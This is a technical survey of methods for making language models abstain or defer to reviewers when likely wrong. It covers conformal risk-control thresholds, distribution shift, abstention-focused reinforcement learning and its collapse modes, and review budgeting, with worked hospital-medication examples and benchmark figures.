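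*LEC* (2025) also aims to control the error rate among accepted answers, on average over calibration sets. Its rule requires the number of errors plus one to be at most the target times the number of accepted answers. This is much less demanding than a confidence bound, but *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which the error rate exceeds the target, even though future cases come from the same source as the calibration set.

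The cause is again the search. A running tally can be kept of the number of errors minus the target error rate times the number of accepted answers. Each newly accepted right answer lowers the tally a little, and each wrong one raises it a lot. The tally therefore goes up and down as the threshold loosens, and a search for the most permissive passing threshold can stop where the tally is low by chance. The repair is to start from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and search only a few cases beyond it. In tests, this gained some coverage over the safe starting point, but little where that point had only a small margin.

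The same 1,000 records, with 300 accepted answers and six errors, lead to quite different figures. The table assumes that the model was right on 600 of the 1,000 records and gives the lowest error rate that each method would certify at this threshold:

| Method | What the figure limits | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact confidence bound | Errors among accepted answers, with 95% confidence | 3.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Errors among accepted answers | 2.4% |
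| *LEC* | Errors among accepted answers, on average (disproved in general) | 2.3% |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Accepted errors among all records, on average | 0.7% |

### Graders, groups and weak scores

The measured error rate depends on how accurately the calibration set is labeled. For open-ended questions, a program or a judge usually decides whether an answer matches the reference. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of the puzzle answers by hand, they found that one word-overlap measure had made 45 mistakes, another had made 13, and a language model used as judge had made four. They calculated that even the judge's few mistakes mean the true error rate could be 5 percentage points higher than the measured one.

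COIN and CIC grade TriviaQA answers by sentence similarity and make no allowance for grading errors. If the hospital's grader had marked six wrong answers correct, the true count would be 12 errors in 300, and the bound would rise from 3.9% to 6.4%, so the threshold would fail the 5% target.

The guarantees also apply only to accepted answers as a whole. Suppose 270 of the 300 accepted answers concern warfarin and contain one error, while the other 30 concern apixaban and contain five. The overall risk is 2%, but one apixaban answer in six is wrong. The hospital could certify each drug separately, but each would need its own labelled records. Thirty apixaban answers couldn't support a 5% target even if all were right.

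A system can meet almost any error target by answering very few questions. Vicuna-13B met a 10% target on CommonsenseQA while accepting only 13% of the questions, partly because its error rate was high. The quality of the confidence score also matters. Qwen2.5-3B and Vicuna-7B were wrong almost equally often on TriviaQA, but at the 5% target Qwen2.5-3B got a threshold in 66 splits and Vicuna-7B in only one.

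Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore add a minimum coverage to the guarantee. Their method must certify both that the error rate is low enough and that the system will answer at least a given share of questions, or refuse to certify anything.

### When the cases change

Most of these proofs assume that future cases come from the same mix as the calibration set. COIN and CIC meet this condition because they split one dataset at random. The condition no longer holds if a hospital changes its record software or opens a children's ward after calibration.

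*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen model using a threshold set on easy questions, with a target error rate of 10%, was wrong on 23.3% of the hard questions it answered. When the threshold was set on hard questions instead, the system abstained on all of them, because no threshold could bring the error rate down to 10%.

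The result depended on how the experiment defined "hard". The 23.3% figure comes from a version in which a separate model rated difficulty. When difficulty was instead defined by the tested model's own confidence, the threshold excluded the hard questions almost by definition, and the problem disappeared. Defining difficulty this way would miss the most important cases, in which the model is confident about difficult questions.

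In the audit of sound and image detectors, Zhou and Wang found that certified thresholds exceeded their limits in 9% to 30% of trials, far more often than allowed, when the test data came from new types of machine or image generator. A more cautious threshold for each group restored the guarantee but drastically reduced coverage.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) shows the same trade-off between wrong answers and abstentions for two small Qwen3 models in nine changed settings. With a target error rate of 5%, methods that set their threshold on the original data mostly found no threshold they could certify, and on the changed data they answered an average of 0.0% of questions for one model and 1.4% for the other. A conformal method that controls a different quantity answered 53.6% of questions for the first model and 73.8% for the second, but 24.5% and 12.1% of those answers were wrong.

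Reweighting can partly solve this problem. If the hospital has labelled old records and unlabelled new ones, it can give more weight to the old records that resemble the new ones. This works only if the mix of records changes but the model's chance of being wrong on each kind of record does not. Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested the idea in 1,024 simulated settings. Their method certified 583 of them when given the correct weights, but only eight when it had to estimate the weights. It made no false certifications in either case. It also gave no certification in a test with a real change of data, from the SQuAD question set to the news questions in NewsQA.

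### Adjusting the threshold during use

The alternative is to keep learning after the system goes live. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for settings with an unreliable check that takes few resources and a trustworthy one that takes many. At the hospital, these could be the confidence score and a pharmacist. The method accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, discards those below a lower one and uses the trustworthy check for those in between.

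It controls two error rates separately. False acceptance is the share of *wrong* answers that the system accepts without a strong check, and false rejection is the share of *right* answers that it discards without one. Risk is a different measure, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a 5% limit on false acceptance allows up to 20 of them through. If the system accepts only 200 answers without a strong check, up to 10% of those could be wrong.

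The system runs the strong check on a random sample of the answers it would otherwise have accepted or discarded, so that it can learn from its mistakes. Without these spot checks, a threshold that was far too low could let errors through indefinitely without anyone noticing.

Suppose the limit on false acceptance is α = 0.05, the system spot-checks a share q = 0.1 of the answers above the upper threshold, and the step size is η = 0.01. When a spot check finds a wrong answer there, the upper threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q = 0.095. Dividing by q compensates for the roughly nine errors that spot checks miss for each one they find. When the strong check finds a wrong answer between the thresholds, the upper threshold falls by ηα = 0.0005. The rises and falls balance when about 5% of wrong answers score above the upper threshold. The lower threshold follows a matching rule for right answers.

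The proof makes no assumption about which questions arrive or how accurate the quick check is, so the method can handle changing data. But it guarantees only that the error rates stay within their limits plus an allowance, which shrinks slowly. With 10% spot checks and 95% confidence, one term of the allowance is still about 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and falls to three only after 100,000. These figures are for the worst case. In experiments on maths problems and small Sudoku puzzles, both error rates settled close to their 15% limits.

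On the Sudoku puzzles, where the strong check examined individual moves, checking every move solved 44.2% of puzzles with an average of 5.32 strong checks each. With both limits at 1%, the method solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer. Using only the weak check solved 33.6%. The reduction was smaller on the hardest maths problems, where the weak check's scores separated right from wrong less clearly. There, the method reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

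Kiyani and colleagues note that the method decides from the weak check's score alone and controls errors only on average over all questions. A hospital could stay within both limits overall while most of its false acceptances came from one ward. The method also assumes the strong check is always right, so it sets the thresholds as if any errors the pharmacist makes were correct.

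## Does training a model to abstain work better than a threshold?

Developers can train a model to write "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, instead of filtering its answers with a threshold. On short factual questions, a leading form of this training is no better than a good confidence score at picking out the wrong answers. Models trained this way still often make fewer errors, mainly because the training also improves their answers, but ordinary accuracy training does that too.

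### Training on "I don't know" labels

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example replies. To teach abstention this way, a developer first has to find out what the model doesn't know. In R-Tuning, as Zhang and colleagues implemented it for their October 2026 comparison, the model first answers every training question. The developer then trains it to write the correct answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if its original answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After training, an "unsure" reply counts as an abstention. Related methods use "I don't know" as the whole reply.

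These labels describe the model as it was before training. Fine-tuning may teach it some of the correct answers while also teaching it to express uncertainty about them. A developer who switches to a newer model has to make the labels again.

### Rewards with three outcomes

Reinforcement learning needs no such labels, because it scores whatever the model writes during training. TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability q of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, while abstaining earns 0. A model that maximised this reward would therefore answer whenever q was above 0.5, which is much too low a threshold for the hospital.

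Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, instead give a reward of 1 for a right answer, c for an abstention and 0 for an error. If the probability of a right answer is q, the average reward for answering is also q, so answering is better than abstaining when q > c. With the hospital's penalties, c is 0.8. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtract λ points for an error. The break-even probability is then λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 4 also gives 0.8.

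All of these are Chow's rule in different units. They describe what a model would do if it maximised its reward, but training doesn't always produce such a model.

### Training the confidence score

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, leaves the decision to a threshold. It trains the model to state a confidence s, between 0 and 1, along with each answer. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

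correct − (s − correct)².

A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.1 scores only −0.01. The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence equals the probability that its answer is right.

RLCR's reward gives a model little incentive to improve on hard questions. If the model's stated confidence is already calibrated, its average reward is q², where q is its probability of answering correctly. Raising accuracy from 5% to 10% then adds only 0.0075 points, compared with 0.05 under a reward for accuracy alone. Che and colleagues prove that correctness needs more weight than the confidence penalty if training is to keep encouraging better answers on all questions, but RLCR weights them equally. This may explain why, when Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with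 RLCR, its accuracy on competition maths peaked around step 400 and then fell, while the confidence penalty kept shrinking.

Calibrated scores can still rank answers badly, so *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the ranking directly. Its method, RLSR, pools 1,536 answers, sorts them by stated confidence and gives each a weight derived from the AURC. In a pool of four, the weights from least to most confident would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. The model gains an answer's weight if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong, so confident errors bring the largest penalties.

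Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several facts. RLSR reached an AURC of 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.51 for RLCR and 0.56 for training on accuracy alone. At 10% coverage, 66.0% of RLSR's answers were right, against 53.5% of RLCR's. But RLSR's stated confidence was off by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for RLCR. RLCR is therefore the better choice for a hospital that wants to read the stated confidence as a probability, unless it recalibrates RLSR.

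The gain was less impressive on medical exam questions. Luo and colleagues set each model's threshold on 1,272 questions, aiming for 75% accuracy, and tested it on another 1,273. RLSR was 78.9% accurate and RLCR was 72.2% accurate, but they answered only 3.0% and 1.4% of the test questions, or about 38 and 18 questions. RLCR would also have exceeded the target if one more of its answers had been right.

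SelectLLM also builds selective prediction into fine-tuning, by optimising the model's performance on the questions it answers. *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction* reports that SelectLLM abstained better than standard baselines on general knowledge, common-sense and medical questions while keeping accuracy high.

### How training can end in a model that always abstains

RLCR and RLSR answer every question during training. When abstaining is itself one of the model's options, training can go badly wrong. Suppose the model answers a question with probability p and otherwise abstains, and answering earns m points on average. The expected reward is p × m. Ordinary reinforcement learning (the policy gradient method) changes p by adjusting a logit, and the push on that logit is

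p(1 − p) × m.

If a model gets an easy question right 95% of the time it tries, m is 0.9 under TruthRL's reward. The push towards answering is 0.225 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0009 at p = 0.001, because a model that almost never tries the question is almost never rewarded for getting it right.

An easy question can end up with such a low p because the model uses some of the same internal features to decide whether to answer easy and hard questions. If the training set has so many hard questions that answering everything loses points on average, the quickest way to improve the reward is to answer all questions less often. The average reward then rises towards zero, so the training log looks healthy even as the model stops answering.

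Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but it can't be relied on to stop the slide. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's gradient contains the same factor as the reward's, p(1 − p), so it shrinks as the reward's does.

Che and colleagues also produced the collapse in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it on a mixture of factual questions that it usually got right and others that it usually got wrong. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to reply, the model still got 94% to 97% of them right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

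A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps but recovered after more than 6,000. Many developers would have stopped the run long before then.

GRPO, a popular training method, creates a further problem because it has the model reply several times to each question and rescales the rewards within that group to a standard spread. If one of 64 replies is a wrong answer and the other 63 abstain, the rescaled penalty is √63, or about 7.9, whether the original penalty was 1 point or 9. Once answers are this rare, GRPO in effect penalizes every error by 1 point, and the break-even point moves back to 0.5.

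Training can also make a model abstain every time. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to cross a maze, with an easily reached safe square as the fallback. With a fallback reward of 0.1, a standard policy gradient method soon stopped using the safe square. At 0.2 it learned something useful but then stalled, and at every tested value from 0.3 up it always went to the safe square and never solved the maze. The network's initial success rate was about 0.2, so only a reward close to that rate worked at all.

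Easy training questions can't be the whole reason TruthRL avoided collapse in published tests. Che and colleagues suggest it did so because the questions were easy enough for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining. But by Zhang and colleagues' figures, Qwen2.5-7B got only about 20% of one question set right before training, well below TruthRL's break-even point of 50%, and it still answered about 20% of the questions after TruthRL training. Starting below the break-even point therefore risks collapse but doesn't guarantee it.

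### How GracefulRL changes the objective

Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, keeps the order of preference (success, then fallback, then error) but maximises logarithms of probabilities:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error)).

Under the ordinary objective, raising the chance of success from 0.001 to 0.002 counts a hundredth as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. If the objective uses the logarithm of that chance instead, the two count equally because both are doublings. Training therefore still strongly pushes a model that nearly always abstains towards solving problems. It does this by dividing the credit for success on a problem among the successful attempts, so a single success in 32 attempts gets a lot of weight.

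The new objective doesn't reproduce Chow's rule exactly. Suppose the model's accuracy q on a problem doesn't depend on how often it answers. The objective is then highest if the model always answers when q ≥ c, and answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q) when q < c. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, it should answer about 22% of the time, while under Chow's rule it would always abstain. A reasoning model can do better by working on the problem first and abstaining if the work goes badly.

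The protection against collapse is also limited, because the proof concerns exact averages and training can only estimate them from a sample of attempts. In the maze with c = 0.8, GracefulRL still ended up always falling back when it used 16 or 32 attempts per update. It needed 64 to keep some successes.

Arora and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems at five levels of caution at once, with c from 0 to 0.8. Each problem ended with a sentence indicating the level, which at c = 0.8 was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, switching the same model from c = 0 to c = 0.8 cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

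The model evidently abstained mostly on problems it would have got wrong. But if it almost never abstained at the boldest setting, these figures imply that it solved about 21% of the problems at that setting and 18% at the cautious one. At the cautious setting, it would then have answered about 27% of the problems and got a third of those wrong, so the 0.8 in the training objective did not produce answers that were 80% likely to be right.

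When the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with c = 0.4, a standard policy gradient method ended up abstaining on every training problem. With the new objective, GracefulRL solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

### Better answers or better abstentions?

None of this shows that a trained model abstains better than a threshold would. Zhang and colleagues compared the two at matched coverage, where both systems answer the same share of questions. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of short factual questions, giving nine pairings of model and question set.

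In their formula for risk, they call the gain from better answers *answering ability* and the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong *distinguishing ability*. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, at 72.7% coverage, the formula gives:

| Percentage points | TruthRL | Threshold on semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Original error rate divided by coverage | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Removed by better answers | −6.1 | 0 |
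| Removed by withholding wrong answers | −32.4 | −32.6 |
| Risk | 16.2 | 22.1 |

TruthRL has the lower risk, but all of its advantage comes from better answers. The threshold is slightly better at withholding wrong ones.

The pattern holds on average across the nine pairings. Of the answers withheld by the threshold on semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning among repeated answers), 84.6% would have been wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. The figure was much lower for P(True), at 74.8%, and for the average token probability, at 59.5%. The latter was only slightly better than withholding answers at random, which would have given about 55%, calculated from the printed figures. TruthRL also improved the answers in every pairing, by 5.1 points on average.

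Zhang and colleagues drew ten extra answers per question to compute semantic entropy, while TruthRL needs none. Their questions also tested general knowledge, where semantic entropy works well. For Llama 3.2 3B, Phillips and colleagues measured an excess AURC (the gap from a perfect ranking) of 0.045 on TriviaQA, but 0.163 on biomedical questions and 0.210 on open-ended medical ones. A threshold on semantic entropy might not keep up with a model trained for the task on the hospital's records.

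### Train for accuracy, then apply a threshold

If the benefit of abstention training is better answers, a developer could train only for better answers and use a threshold to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS. The developer first trains the model with reinforcement learning that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, then fits a probe to the trained model's hidden states and accepts answers whose probe scores reach the threshold.

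They compared it with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a reinforcement learning method that recalculates the credit for abstaining during training. The figures are average risks, in percent. Coverage differs from row to row, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Threshold on the original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy training, then a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
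| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL (three versions) | 27.4 | 31.2 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 22.6 |

The recipe beats R-Tuning by 8.1 points, TruthRL by 1.5 and UCPO by 9.4. A threshold on the original model was enough to beat R-Tuning and UCPO, even though both methods were designed to teach abstention.

The recipe's lead over TruthRL is much less secure. It won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average lead comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where it was 5.1 points ahead. On the other two models it was 0.3 points behind. The two methods seem about equal on non-reasoning models. The recipe may be better on reasoning models, but one model is too few to be sure.

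Accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the original model using the same kind of threshold. However, it often made the model's own confidence signals worse, especially for Llama, where semantic entropy and P(True) became much worse at ranking answers. The probe kept working because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one after training. A hospital that updates its model should also refit the probe and choose the threshold again on new labelled records.

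### Changing the level of caution later

A threshold is easy to change. If the hospital decides that wrong entries are twice as harmful as it had thought, it can raise the threshold the same day and certify the new setting with the methods for calibration sets. A model trained to abstain has only one coverage. The hospital can still compute an upper bound on the model's error rate from labelled records, but if the bound is too high, it has to train the model further.

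Even retraining may not change coverage much. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In theory, these versions should answer only when their confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, so coverage should fall as the reward rises. But in eight of the nine pairings, coverage varied by less than 5 points.

In further runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered nearly everything when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for an error. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, although answering still had the higher expected reward at any confidence above 5%. GRPO's rescaling of rewards probably contributes to this. On a question that the model always gets wrong, rescaling means that an abstention 0.1 points better than an error is reinforced as strongly as one a full point better.

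Adding a threshold to a model that already abstains can withhold more answers, but it can't recover an answer that the model never wrote. Zhang and colleagues added a threshold to Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL, and the combination sometimes beat their own method at low coverage.

GracefulRL is the best evidence that trained abstention can be adjusted. One model covers five levels of caution, and the user picks one by changing a sentence. The levels also carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score for abstaining, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. But five settings are far coarser than a threshold, and Arora and colleagues tested only the sentences they had trained on. New levels might not work reliably, as Moon found with a small model.

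Nobody appears to have compared GracefulRL with the train-then-threshold recipe. Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL had more successes than RLCR plus a threshold at the same error rate. But RLCR's accuracy had declined during training, so some of that lead may come from better answers rather than better abstentions. A fair test would train the same Qwen3 model for accuracy alone, fit a probe, and compare the two on the same maths problems at each of GracefulRL's five coverages. Until then, a threshold is the safer default for single answers, because it works at least as well on the evidence so far and is much easier to adjust.

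The case for training is stronger when the fallback is a series of actions. Arora and colleagues had a Qwen3-4B model play Minesweeper, a puzzle in which uncovering a mine ends the game. A game counted as a fallback if the model reached the last turn without hitting a mine or finishing the puzzle. Compared with training that rewarded only success, GracefulRL with c = 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the error rate from 17.0% to 6.0%. A threshold on the final answer can't do this, because the agent has already made the risky moves by then.

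### One training example

Abstention training doesn't always need much data. In a November 2026 experiment, *AbstentionOPSD* changed Qwen3-4B's behaviour with ten updates on a single problem, which asks for the price of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. A frozen copy of the model is instructed to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. The model being trained learns to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing that instruction. Nobody has to supply an answer or label the problem as unanswerable.

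On 744 test questions in maths, history and science, the share handled correctly rose from 66.9% to 86.6%. The instruction alone gave 81.9%, and one pass of training on 1,120 problems gave 82.8%. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, but accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly, from 90.6% to 87.1%, and mistaken abstentions rose from zero to 3.2%.

The gain disappeared when the experimenters trained on the payphone problem with the missing rate restored, so it depended on the missing information rather than the wording or the arithmetic. Before training, Qwen3-4B still gave an unsupported answer 43% of the time when its reasoning had identified the flaw in an unanswerable question. After training, this fell to 4.5%. A probe fitted to the original model detected unanswerable questions equally well before and after training, so the training mostly changed whether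 the model acted on information it already had.

The method isn't reliable for every model or example. Qwen3-1.7B finished at 73.1%, below the 75.5% it reached with the instruction alone, and two of the other unanswerable problems tried produced almost no improvement in Qwen3-4B. The method also depends on the instructed copy abstaining when it should. It might help with the patient whose medication pages are missing, but if the model confidently misreads a local drug abbreviation, the copy will probably misread it too.

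## When should a case go to a reviewer, and how much does review help?

When the hospital's system defers a case instead of abstaining, the accuracy of the forms depends on the pharmacist as well as the model. The confidence bounds on accepted answers don't cover the pharmacist's entries.

Let c be the coverage, a the share of accepted answers that are right, and h the share of deferred cases that the reviewer gets right. The share of all cases that end with a right answer is

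R = c·a + (1 − c)·h.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call R the reliability of the combined system. Suppose the hospital accepts 70% of the model's answers and 90% of those are right. If the pharmacist gets 80% of the deferred cases right (h = 0.8), R is 0.63 + 0.24 = 0.87. If the pharmacist gets 70% right, R is 0.84. To reach 0.88 without changing the model or the threshold, the hospital needs h to be at least (0.88 − 0.63)/0.3, or about 0.833.

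Deferral improves on accepting everything only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the deferred cases. If the model is right on 80% of all records, it is right on about 57% of the deferred ones. A pharmacist who gets 80% of those right raises the total from 0.80 to 0.87, but one who gets 50% right lowers it to 0.78. R is a weighted average of a and h, so it can't exceed the larger one. h can change when the hospital moves the threshold, because different cases then reach the pharmacist.

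### Sending cases to where the reviewer is strong

A confidence threshold selects the cases where the model does poorly, but the reviewer may do poorly on them too. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about a badly scanned record, and the pharmacist reviewing it has a 62% chance. On a second record that uses a local drug abbreviation, the model has an 80% chance and the pharmacist 98%. A threshold would defer the badly scanned record first, even though review would raise the chance of a correct answer by only 2 percentage points there, compared with 18 on the second record.

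*Learning to defer* trains a system to take the reviewer's strengths into account. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel had a classifier defer some cases to a human decision maker, aiming to make decisions more accurate and fairer. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) introduced a training objective for a model that both predicts and defers. "Consistent" means roughly that, with enough data, minimising the objective leads to the best combination of predictions and deferrals.

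Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, describe these methods as learning the predictor and the deferral rule together from a fixed set of labelled cases. Other methods leave the model unchanged and learn only when to defer, which is more realistic for a hospital that rents its model. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, consider it impractical to retrain a trillion-parameter model to suit a particular expert. They prefer to choose experts who are good at the questions that are hard for the model.

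### When reviewers are short of time

The hospital may have more doubtful records than its pharmacist can check in a day. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking the cases by

(chance of being wrong × ease of repair × severity) / cost of review.

They tested the new score on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained planted errors, and reviews were limited to 144. Ranking by risk alone caught about 142 of the 360 wrong answers, and the new score caught 144. But the evidence supplied was enough to correct only about 43 of the errors caught by the risk ranking, compared with about 102 of those caught by the new score. After those corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 72% under the new score.

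The new ranking favoured errors that were easy to fix, such as a wrong number, and left more of the severe errors unreviewed. In the run that Park and colleagues break down by error type, the ranking missed every answer that overstated the scope of the evidence. The experiment also used fixed rules in place of human reviewers and gave no credit for catching an error that couldn't be corrected. At the hospital, deleting a wrong "warfarin" has some value even if nobody can identify the right drug.

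Reviews also take time, and every deferred case delays the ones behind it. Saketos and colleagues model this as a queue and show that the system should defer less as the queue grows. In their main simulations, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. One question arrives every round, and the experts finish a case in 35% of rounds. Without a queue, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right, as in the cost rule with a review fee. With the queue included, their formula gives a threshold of at most 69%, even when no cases are waiting. The threshold falls as cases accumulate, and when eight are waiting, the queue is full and the system has to accept every answer.

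The system must also learn how often its answers are right at each confidence level, but without spot checks it gets feedback only on the cases it defers. If a few reviews at one level happen to find correct answers, the system could accept every later answer there. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm therefore assumes a low accuracy at each level until enough reviews show otherwise.

This caution helped on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Qwen3-4B answered each question 20 times, and even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the agreement rate as the chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best version of the learning algorithm. That simpler policy did much better on two sets of maths problems, where agreement was more informative. The simulated experts were always right, so these results concern how to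 ration review rather than how much it improves the answers.

### Cascades, and the "Fail Fast, or Ask" experiment

The reviewer can also be a larger model. In a *cascade*, a small model answers first and passes the case to a larger one if its confidence is low. A *router* instead chooses a model for each question, often before any has answered. Chatrath and colleagues cite FrugalGPT (2023) as a cascade that learns to reach a target accuracy at a lower cost, and RouteLLM as a router trained on data about which answers people prefer. The reliability formula still applies, with h as the larger model's accuracy on the cases passed to it. That may be well below its usual accuracy, because questions that are hard for a small model are often hard for a large one too.

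Zellinger and Thomson first tested a simpler system in which a reasoning model defers directly to a human expert. They used 500 questions from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and treated longer reasoning as a sign of doubt. Qwen3 235B-A22B got 2.8% of the questions wrong. When the system deferred the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning, the error rate on the rest fell to either 1% or 0.5% (the paper gives both figures). DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to about 3% when it deferred up to 20% of questions, and most of that drop came from the first 7.5%.

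The signal failed for OpenAI's o3, whose error rate of 3.8% did not improve. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI had optimised the length of o3's reasoning in a way that weakened its connection with difficulty. A hospital would therefore have to retest the signal whenever it changed models.

No human took part. The paper assumes that the expert answers every deferred question instantly and perfectly, but its error rates count only the questions the model kept, so they would be the same however often the expert was wrong. The figures for Qwen3 imply that it was right on roughly 70% to 75% of the questions it deferred. Those questions were some of the hardest in the collection, and an expert who got fewer of them right than Qwen3 did would make the whole system less accurate than Qwen3 alone. The improvement is also based on few cases, because Qwen3 made only 14 errors when it answered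 every question itself.

The full "Fail Fast, or Ask" system puts a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model. Llama answers each question and estimates the chance that its answer is right by the P(True) method. If the estimate is high, the system accepts the answer, and if it is very low, the question goes straight to the human. The reasoning model gets the questions in between. These are the results with DeepSeek R1 as the reasoning model:

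| Share of questions that skip DeepSeek R1 | Average accuracy on questions not deferred | Time saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | – | – |
| 50% | 93% | 26% | 36% |
| 60% | 91% | 37% | 46% |
| 75% | 85% | 55% | 64% |

The accuracy figures are averages over deferral rates from 0% to 20%. Skipping R1 on half of the questions saved only 26% of the time, compared with the 36% or so expected from simple arithmetic, because the questions that still reached R1 were harder and took longer. Zellinger and Thomson call this effect "latency drag".

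The cascade also uses more of the expert's time. When half of the questions skipped the reasoning model, the system had to defer 15% to 20% of them to get its error rate below that of the reasoning model with no deferral. The cascade is a poor choice if the pharmacist's extra time costs more than the computing saved.

### How much review 16 agents needed

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, studied how much human review an agent needs to reach a given reliability. Their method is called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). They ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases from the CliniCARE-Bench benchmark. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the time of the scan and the relevant blood results, apply the clinical definition, and answer "yes", "no" or one of two kinds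 of "indeterminate". It also states its confidence as a percentage, and the system defers the case if the confidence is below a threshold.

For each system, they used the first half of the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review while keeping estimated reliability at least 5 percentage points above the target. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability also reached the target. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the 5-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

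Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the deferred cases right, whatever the system or threshold, but nobody reviewed those cases. The table shows five of the 16 systems at a target of 76%. Accuracy alone and AUROC come from the first half of the cases, and the other figures come from the second half.

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC of stated confidence | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Reviewer success needed to qualify |
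|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | Can't qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. By the reliability formula, about 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's accepted answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

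Both systems ended well above the 76% target, so 39.2% and 29.6% were more review than they needed to reach it. Part of the excess comes from the safety margin. The rest arises because the agents state only a few different confidence values, so the threshold can move only in large steps. A fairer comparison is the least review each system needed to reach the same estimated reliability on the test cases. For 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 5 needed 12.0% review and GPT-5.4 needed 29.3%. For 85%, they needed 29.6% and 59.2%. These figures are less certain, though, because they come from trying thresholds on the test cases themselves.

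GLM-5.2 needed the least review and its estimated reliability was just above the target, but its lower bound was only 72.5%. Because 89% of its answers were accepted without review, even perfect reviewers couldn't have raised the bound to 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values, and only reviewing every answer met the target with the margin. Its 90% is therefore the reviewers' assumed success rate.

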